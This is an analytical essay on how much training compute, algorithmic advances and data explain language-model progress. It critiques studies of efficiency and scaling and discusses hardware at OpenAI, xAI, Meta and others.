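The rise from one model to the other doesn't have this problem, because any starting point cancels out. Mertens and colleagues report in an appendix that the log-odds rose by 2.5 in total. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the difference between the two companies +0.3 and the model-specific term −1.3. The increase in compute therefore more than accounts for the improvement, but GPT-4.5 did worse for its compute than the equation would predict from OpenAI's other models. This is better evidence for the importance of compute than the 88%, if the compute figures and β are right.

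### Efficient and inefficient developers

Some developers got much more out of their compute than others. The study estimates the largest gap at 61-fold, between the most efficient companies, Nvidia and Microsoft, and the group of small developers. DeepSeek, the least efficient of the ten named companies, is estimated to be 2.3 times as efficient as that group, so the largest gap among the named companies is about 27-fold. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show any advantage over small developers.

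Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After allowing for the developer, the release period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialisation and fine-tuning as reasons. Some of the spread must also come from errors in the compute figures, because the equation has no separate term for them.

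Better methods made the most visible difference to small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 16.6% with about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction in compute. Including small developers, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

The Minitron example is weaker than it looks because Nvidia made the model by cutting down a larger one with 15 billion parameters and then using distillation. Training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual approximation. That is more than Flan-UL2 used, so creating the skill in the first place took a lot of compute.

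The same analysis on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, covered 785 models. Compute's share of the best score was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress was equivalent to 11 times more compute instead of 7.5, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Method therefore seems to matter more in mathematics than in general knowledge, perhaps because some developers trained their models specifically for it.

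### Does compute cause the difference?

The equation measures correlation. To learn what compute causes, a researcher would ideally train the same model twice, changing only the amount of compute. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, compare this ideal experiment with the cheaper methods researchers use. They regard confounding as the main threat to studies of existing models. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the result, making the two rise together even if neither affects the other.

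Money may account for some of the apparent effect of compute, since it pays for staff and data as well as chips. The developer term in the equation removes any advantage that a company has in all of its models, but not an advantage that only some of them have. If a company gives its largest model its best data and most experienced staff, the estimated effect of compute will include the resulting improvement.

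Time also complicates the comparison, because developers learned more about how to train models and how to do well on tests while compute was growing. König and colleagues cite a range of evidence that developers increasingly choose training data that resemble benchmark tasks. One study they describe gave existing models additional training on material relevant to the test, and found that this was an important driver of the apparent gains in efficiency. A newer model may therefore score better for its compute without being more capable in general.

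The period term should absorb changes that affect everyone, but the equation places the entire gain from shared progress between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Research on training methods did not stop in the middle of 2024, so a change in the kinds of model that people submitted to the leaderboard seems a more likely explanation. Mertens and colleagues also tried quarterly periods and smooth trends over time instead of three periods, and the shares of variation hardly changed. This makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of dates, but finer dates can't separate better methods from more preparation for the test.

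König and colleagues also warn against pooling different model families, since the same change can affect each one differently. The study's own appendix gives an example. The last column of the table below converts the published estimates of shared progress into multiples of compute, using the method that gave 7.5 for the full sample.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds from ten times more compute | Shared progress as a multiple of compute |
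|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7 |
| Major developers, larger half | 61 | 0.47 | 51 |

Among the large models of major developers, extra compute had little more than half the effect it had in the full sample, and shared progress contributed far more. With 61 models these numbers are rough, and the estimates behind the multiples of 2.2 and 1.7 are statistically indistinguishable from no progress. Still, large models from major developers are the ones that reach the frontier. With a β of 0.47, the rise in compute from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points of improvement in log-odds, which is still most of the improvement but no longer all of it. Mertens and colleagues checked whether β had changed over time and found no significant difference, but that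 doesn't settle whether β is lower for large models.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that 98% of models stay below for each amount of pretraining compute, then checks whether models from the following months also stay below it. On MMLU-Pro they did, to within two percentage points, so the best score available for a given amount of compute was fairly stable. On MATH Level 5, too many newer models scored above the estimated limit. The paper also tests about 2,400 further models from April 2024 to March 2026, and in this group the limit on MATH rose mainly for models with high compute.

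This supports the MIT study's account, in which compute sets a fairly firm limit on broad knowledge and a looser one on mathematics. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with independent data, because both studies rely on the same leaderboard. *Prescriptive Scaling* also reports that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of that size have usually been trained on more text, which takes more compute, so compute also explains some of that rise.

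### How good are the compute figures?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their leading models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website of Alan D. Thompson, an independent analyst (not the Thompson on the MIT team). Thompson (2026) writes that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means about 1 to 3 trillion, and possibly 4. He starts his estimates of training data from the parameter estimate, so an error in the parameter estimate can carry over into the data estimate.

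Thompson bases his estimates partly on benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, which assumes that better models used more compute. If a regression on these estimates then finds a link between compute and MMLU-Pro scores, it is partly recovering that assumption. Thompson also uses other clues, including prices and the size of data centres, and xAI later confirmed his estimate of 3 trillion parameters for Grok-3 and Grok-4. He also reports a less successful estimate, of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o. A method that tests how many facts a model knows suggests about 720 billion, with a range of 241 billion to 2.1 trillion.

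GPT-4.5 matters most because the frontier result depends on it. The study gives it about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is almost certainly too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At the top of both ranges, with every chip running at full 16-bit speed throughout, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a more realistic utilisation of 40%, the range is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the pretraining GPT-5 would have needed to match OpenAI's old rate of growth at 10²⁷ FLOP, a quarter of the study's figure for GPT-4.5.

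With Epoch's range and the original β, compute would account for 1.7 to 2.2 points, rather than 2.9, of the 2.5-point improvement. If the compute estimate is too high, that would also help explain why GPT-4.5 looked so inefficient for an OpenAI model.

Mertens and colleagues saw the risk and repeated the analysis without the 16 models. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with 73.2%, and compute still makes the largest contribution, at +1.5. However, the table for this check gives a total improvement of 2.5, while its rows add up to 1.2 and the scores of the two models imply 1.8.

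The compute figure for DeepSeek V3 also seems wrong. This mixture-of-experts model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. The study's figure of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches a calculation with all 671 billion. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which lowers compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5. DeepSeek's methods would then deserve much more of the credit, and its low efficiency ranking would be at least partly due to the miscount. So the check doesn't show that the frontier result holds without the estimated models.

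### What reasoning models change

Estimating training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out reinforcement learning, but this hardly matters for most of the models in the study. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until about September 2024 used roughly 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the additional training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

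That training improved performance a lot for the compute it used. Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, though it calls this a rough figure from limited data. In a regression like the MIT study's, such a gain would count as developer skill or a quirk of the model. That would be partly right, because somebody had to invent the method. But reinforcement learning takes compute too, and by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months. Reasoning models also use more run-time compute, which the equation leaves out.

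For this reason Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1. When they included those models, the shares of variation stayed the same, but progress at the frontier depended less on compute, which was still the largest factor. Their data end in March 2025, just as reasoning models were replacing other models at the frontier. GPT-5, which Epoch AI thinks outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less training compute, came out five months later.

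## Can better algorithms and data replace compute?

Better methods and data can replace some compute. They have let developers match older models with far less training compute, but some of the most valuable methods seem to save far more in large training runs than in small ones. Developers also need compute to find out which methods work.

### Effective compute

Researchers usually describe a better method by how much compute it saves. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score, and a new one needs only 2 × 10²³. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so a developer who spends the full 10²⁴ FLOP on the new method has:

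effective compute = 10²⁴ × 5 = 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The chips still perform only 10²⁴ operations. The larger number means the new model should be about as capable as one trained with the old method and five times as much compute.

This treats a fivefold better method as equivalent to five times more chip time, which is only right if the gain is the same at every scale. A method that cuts the chip time needed by a factor of 5 in a small experiment might cut it by a factor of 2 or 50 in a large training run.

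### The 22,000-fold estimate

The best-known estimate of progress in pretraining methods comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then added the date to Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula, so that each parameter and each token of training data counted for more each year. They estimated from the fitted formula that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months.

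Ho and colleagues calculated that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Other researchers often quote this number for 2012–2023, the period the data cover. Ho and colleagues called their calculation a naive extrapolation, and they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data.

The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, small differences in the halving time compound enormously:

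halving every 14.3 months: 2^(108/14.3) ≈ 190-fold

halving every 4.5 months: 2^(108/4.5) ≈ 17 million-fold

The data are consistent with anything from a modest gain to an implausibly large one, so 22,000 is only a rough central estimate. Over the same period, physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement in performance to this growth and 5–40% to better methods.

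The estimate has other problems. Developers adopted new methods and bought more chips at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula doesn't separate better data from better use of the same data. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the study, argued that this assumption could seriously bias the result. Anson Ho, the study's first author, has since conceded in Epoch AI's newsletter that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

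Ho and colleagues also warned that some recent inventions might bring little or no benefit in much smaller models, a warning that later proved important.

### Which methods produced the gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual methods. They took a small modern transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

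- the activation function, a simple calculation that each layer applies to its numbers
- the positional encoding, which records where each token stands in the text
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the model within a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training
- the optimiser, the rule for turning errors into adjustments

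Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and was the leading kind of language model before transformers. Multiplying all the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes at once produced a measured gain of only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlap.

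Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small to explain the factor of 22,000.

They found a possible explanation when they varied the scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By contrast, undoing most of the changes made to transformers since 2017 made them less efficient by about the same factor at every scale.

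The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is a/C^p for an LSTM and b/C^q for a transformer, where C is compute and q is larger than p. Setting the two losses equal shows that the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute a transformer needs for the same result is proportional to C^(1 − p/q). If q were a third larger than p, for example, this ratio would grow as C^0.25, so each tenfold increase in compute would multiply it by about 1.8, and six such increases by about 32.

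Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they use as the typical compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

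The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The invention in the second row is unusual because it changes only how a developer divides the compute. At the small scales that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two rules give nearly the same efficiency.

### Why some methods need compute to pay off

If these results are right, knowing the best methods helps a developer with a large cluster much more than one with a few chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, better methods might have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. They compare this with the 32-fold improvement over a decade that would follow from Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in performance every two years. At this small scale, better hardware would have mattered more than better algorithms.

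Measured algorithmic progress can also continue without new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before but with the same methods. The series appears to improve in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. Anyone who reports a rate of algorithmic progress should therefore say which older method they used for comparison.

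*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme version of this idea to examine how fast AI could improve if AI systems took over the research. The usual model multiplies the quality of methods by training compute, so a sudden improvement in methods raises capability proportionally. In the extreme version, better methods help only up to a limit set by training compute. Even brilliant automated researchers would then have to wait for more chips before most of their ideas improved capability.

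The same paper calls the evidence that progress has favoured large scales conclusive, which is too strong. As Epoch AI points out, Gundlach and colleagues kept their LSTM runs below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 352-fold gain comes from extrapolating a trend across about five more orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the slope change the result a lot, and an earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTMs look more efficient. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale seems fairly solid, but the estimate of that advantage at the frontier is close to a guess.

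### Progress without more compute

Other methods help a developer whose compute is limited. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compute-independent methods, which give similar gains at small and large scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help little, or even do harm, until the developer has enough compute. It classes the transformer and mixture-of-experts designs as compute-dependent and estimates from published results that they give 20- to 50-fold and 7- to 11-fold gains, respectively. The compute-independent methods it lists give gains of at most about 1.7-fold.

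The estimate of 11 for mixture-of-experts is weak because it comes from comparing the chip-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of 2 for the same method. The two teams agree that the transformer depends on scale but disagree about mixture-of-experts, one of the most widely used methods since.

Sanderson and colleagues tested some of the methods with nanoGPT, a small program for training versions of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained two models, one with about 50 million parameters and one with about 110 million, for 50,000 steps each. A gain above 1 means the model needed fewer steps than the standard version to reach the same loss.

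| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary positional embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

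The paper's main result is a combined gain of up to 3.5 from compute-independent methods. But the gain fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd because the benefit of these methods isn't supposed to depend on scale. The paper covers only two sizes, so it is unclear whether the gain would level off at 1.8 or disappear in a large model.

The results for the compute-dependent methods are also hard to interpret. According to the paper, both did slightly worse than the standard version in the larger model. Yet the same table gives both a lower final loss, which should mean gains of at least 1 by the paper's own definition. Either way, both did better in the larger model than in the smaller one, but the experiment doesn't show the large benefits that the theory predicts at much greater scale.

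FlashAttention reorganises the calculations so that a chip spends less time moving data to and from its slower memory. The number of operations hardly changes, but training the larger model took 320 minutes instead of 484, a saving of about a third in chip time. A developer that can't buy more chips can use such improvements to get more FLOP out of the ones it has, at least until utilisation approaches its limits.

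Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Their experiments support this for small gains but don't show that a developer with little compute could keep up with the leaders by inventing better methods, since, according to the paper, the most valuable inventions tend to depend on compute.

### How fast do methods improve?

Published estimates of the yearly fall in pretraining compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. For training as a whole, including post-training, Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he adds that the number might change from day to day. His 2024 study implies about 2.7-fold a year for pretraining alone, and Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies 2.1-fold.

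People disagree partly because they measure different things. Some estimate how fast the most capable models would improve if developers had no more compute than before. Others estimate how quickly followers can catch up, measured by how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Catching up is probably easier, because followers know the goal is achievable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the outputs of the models they are trying to match.

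Researchers can measure how fast the compute needed for a given test score falls by listing the models that reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fitting a line to their compute over time. One researcher did this for models released between March 2023 and September 2025, scoring each model by its average on ten tests. Averaged across scores, the compute required fell 16-fold a year by one method of averaging and almost 60-fold by another. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, and each line was fitted to at most eight models.

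A critic objected that the result was mainly due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. He argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make later models look efficient by comparison. When the researcher repeated the calculation without them, the higher figure fell from 57 to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16, and the critic accepted that the two models were not the main cause. Still, the higher figure is not very reliable, since removing just two models reduced it by almost a quarter.

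Other problems push the estimate upwards. Newer models are often better prepared for well-known tests, and many replace some training compute with run-time compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, on a range of tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it generated so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to use.

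By the end of the exchange, the two sides' estimates were fairly close. For the year to September 2026, the researcher expected the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model to fall about 20-fold, and the critic expected about 13-fold. There is a good case that the compute needed to match an existing model falls more than threefold a year, but neither figure measures how quickly a developer at the frontier could improve its best model without more chips.

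### Is algorithmic progress really progress in data?

If methods became ten times more efficient each year, they would have become about a million times more efficient between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. Epoch AI's newsletter calls this implausible because the two models have fairly similar designs. It suggests that the gain comes partly from methods that work better at scale, but mostly from data.

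Developers used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now carefully select and rewrite text, generate large amounts of it with other models, and aim much of it at the tasks they want their models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over a billion dollars according to the newsletter. Distillation shows how much compute well-chosen data can save. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities with 3% of the parent's training compute.

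Researchers have also tested the effects of data and training methods separately. They trained small models, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, on different combinations of public datasets and public training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. Replacing the oldest dataset with the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while replacing the oldest recipe with the newest cut it by a factor of only 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent of each other.

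This is the most direct evidence for the data argument, but it comes from small models and ten fairly easy tests. Small models can't store much information, so they may benefit most from careful filtering. A large model may do better with a bigger, less selective dataset than with many passes through a small one.

The experiment also understates the value of methods meant to make large training runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues note that some of the changes they tested save little compute but make training more stable. A method that keeps a huge training run from failing might show no benefit in a small test, where training would have succeeded without it.

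Gundlach and colleagues' own results also suggest a limit on how much better data has contributed. Their reconstruction includes no improvement in data, yet it falls only 6.5 times short of the 22,000-fold gain. If the reconstruction is correct, data contributed a factor of at most 6.5 to that estimate, and perhaps less, since other omitted improvements could account for the gap. They also cite a comparison of older web datasets in which most were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, although the paper that made the comparison claimed a factor of 10 for its own new dataset.

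The two sides are partly arguing about different measures. Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues, measured loss on text, while the data experiment measured test scores. A developer who adds thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data may improve a model's mathematics a great deal without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia articles. Methods may therefore explain most of the historical fall in loss, while data explains much of the recent rise in test scores. This would also fit the MIT finding that developers differ more in efficiency on mathematics than on general knowledge.

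Spending on people who write and label data probably matters less than it appears to. Developers spend much more on researchers and experiments, and much of the improvement in data comes from automated filtering and generation. These improvements are counted as data, but they also depend on compute. A developer has to train models on the filtered data and compare them to decide whether a new filter works, and has to run a capable model, often for a very long time, to produce synthetic data.

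### The compute needed to find better methods

Methods that depend on scale are hard to discover in small experiments. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, multi-query attention needed about 50% more compute than the standard design, so a team that tested it only at that size would have rejected it. Methods that look good in short runs can also perform worse than expected in long ones, as Khatri and colleagues found in reinforcement learning.

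Developers therefore test promising ideas at several sizes before they commit to a full training run. Epoch AI calls these tests "derisking runs" and, in its estimate of OpenAI's spending, leaves them out of the cost of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models.

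That left about $4.5 billion for everything else, roughly 32 times the $141 million that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent on all its research and development compute in a later twelve-month period. The $4.5 billion paid for synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released, as well as tests of new methods. Some of the experiments may have been wasteful, so we can't conclude that OpenAI needed so many. But a leading developer still chose to spend far more on exploration than on training the models it sold.

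This gives developers with many chips an advantage in methods as well as scale. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of chips can also have benefits, because it forces smaller developers to be efficient and makes them more willing to try risky ideas. Trying an idea that fails costs far more when the training run is many times larger. Smaller developers sometimes invent important methods, as DeepSeek has, but they have less compute to check whether those methods still work at the largest scales.

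If followers can learn which methods work from the leaders' papers and models, they should be able to skip many experiments and use a larger share of their compute for final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, since the share of its spending that went to final runs was more than twice OpenAI's. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, because its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single family of models, Hailuo, whose training cost is very uncertain. Excluding Hailuo's final runs would lower the share from about 23% to about 12%, but 12% is too low, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

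## Do the developers with the most hardware build the most capable models?

The developers with the most hardware generally build the most capable models, but there are large exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic led in coding in 2026, and both are among the three developers with the most chips. Meta, however, trained a very large model and never released it, and xAI fell behind its rivals while running two of the biggest data centres in the world. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the leaders with far fewer chips.

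Epoch AI estimates how much hardware, owned or rented, five large developers could use for research, training and serving customers. The 2025 figures below come from that estimate, and most of the 2024 figures come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, which SpaceX bought in February 2026.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 |
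|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's numbers are fairly solid because the company disclosed its data centres' power capacity, and a separate estimate based on its cloud spending gives nearly the same result for 2025. Anthropic's 2025 figure relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of its own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's, although cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain much of the difference between the two ratios. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta involve a lot of guesswork about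 how their parent companies divide their chips.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, probably took about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute, so the company trained the model across several.

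GPT-4.5's extra compute seems to have improved it about as much as expected. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow measured how test scores rose with compute across Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, then used that trend to project from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the projection. This is a rough check because it assumes that OpenAI's models improve with compute at the same rate as Meta's.

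Even so, GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for input as it did with GPT-4o, and ten times as much for output. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI concludes that it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, and very likely took less training compute. It explains the saving with a simplified example. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods for training reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pretraining:

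old method: $200 million + $2 million = $202 million

new method: $20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The dollar figures are only illustrative. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 actually cost slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million to train.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch suggests this would have taken too long. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run, which matters in reinforcement learning because the model has to produce a huge number of attempts. OpenAI would also have needed more experiments and more high-quality training problems. At the time, Anthropic's models were better at coding than OpenAI's, and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. This account is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

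GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than its predecessor, even though its final training run was probably smaller. OpenAI's hardware more than quadrupled during 2025, and its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion. People who treat GPT-5 as proof that hardware matters less than it used to overlook this growth. If OpenAI also used a bigger model to generate some of GPT-5's training data, the final run's compute leaves out part of what went into the model itself.

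The saving may also have been temporary. If post-training starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up with pretraining after eight months. Further growth at that rate would then multiply total training compute. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

### Colossus and Grok

xAI, founded in 2023, trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It then built Colossus 1 near Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 chips in operation by September 2024. Semafor reported that the site had taken less than six months to become operational, and that industry experts doubted whether xAI had the power or the technical ability to run so many chips at once. By February 2025 Colossus 1 had about 200,000 chips. Colossus 2 added about 110,000 newer ones by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026.

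xAI's Colossus 1 was the largest single AI data centre by computing capacity from September 2024 until June 2025, according to Epoch AI. But xAI never had the most hardware overall. At the end of 2024 it had about half as much as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which spread their chips over more sites. At the end of 2025 it probably had the least of the five developers. Citing Grok as the product of the world's largest collection of chips confuses the size of one data centre with a developer's total hardware.

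The training compute of the Grok models is uncertain. If Grok 4 cost $500 million and an H100 costs $2 an hour, the money would pay for 250 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is:

250 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is within the range estimated for GPT-4.5, but the real price per hour and the utilisation could both be quite different.

By 2026 xAI's own leaders considered Grok inferior to rival models. In April, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, told staff that the company was "clearly behind", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some xAI employees were using Claude for coding. A few months later, when Grok 4.5 was available, Elon Musk told Tesla employees to use Grok because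 it was cheaper but conceded that rival models were better, according to Electrek's *Musk tells Tesla staff to switch to Grok*.

Musk mostly blamed the organisation. He wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around", and Fortune (2026) reported that nine of its eleven other co-founders had left. Losing so many senior people could easily hold back a company with plenty of chips, although some may have left because Grok was already behind.

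### Where the 11% figure comes from

News stories often say that xAI used only about 11% of its hardware, and some apply the number to Colossus 1, but it originally described something else.

Nicolls's memo called the training performance of xAI's chips "embarrassingly low", but Business Insider's story about it gives no percentage. Stephanie Palazzolo's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* (The Information, 2026) reports that xAI's model FLOPs utilisation, the share of peak speed its chips achieved in training, had been around 11% in recent weeks, citing someone who had seen the data in an internal memo. The article describes a stock of about 500,000 Nvidia chips. Colossus 1 has about 230,000, so the figure must cover more than that site.

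A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting above 40% utilization, but that xAI's 11% was appallingly low. At 40%, xAI could have done the same work with about 137,500 chips instead of 500,000.

The 11% in Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* is model FLOPs utilisation, which is low when chips spend most of their time waiting for data. The chips may well have been running, although the headline suggests that nine out of ten were switched off. The figure is good evidence that xAI had a serious software problem in the spring of 2026. But it comes from one anonymous person and covers only a few weeks, so it doesn't show how efficiently xAI trained its earlier models.

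Tom's Hardware offers a different explanation for the trouble at Colossus 1, citing an outside report that attributes it to the site's mixture of chip generations. Mixing chips can slow training. In a typical large run, every chip has to finish its share of a step before the next begins, so faster chips sit idle until slower ones finish, unless the software divides the work unevenly. But the claim that the mixture made the site unusable for training Grok is overstated. xAI trained Grok 3 there before the newest chips arrived. Those chips make up only about 30,000 of the 230,000, and the company could have used them for separate jobs.

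### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one called Behemoth. The company trained Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, about an eighth of the hardware that Epoch estimates Meta's AI researchers had at the end of 2024. This was the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, but the company never released the model.

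Epoch estimates that Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B used about twice as much as GPT-4, so Behemoth's total would be above roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is consistent with the reported hardware, since 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would do that many operations in about 55 days.

Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Behemoth used more, but according to Epoch it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models on benchmarks. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer using as much compute as the leaders without producing a leading model. But outsiders could never test Behemoth, so the comparison relies on Meta's published scores, and more post-training might have improved the model.

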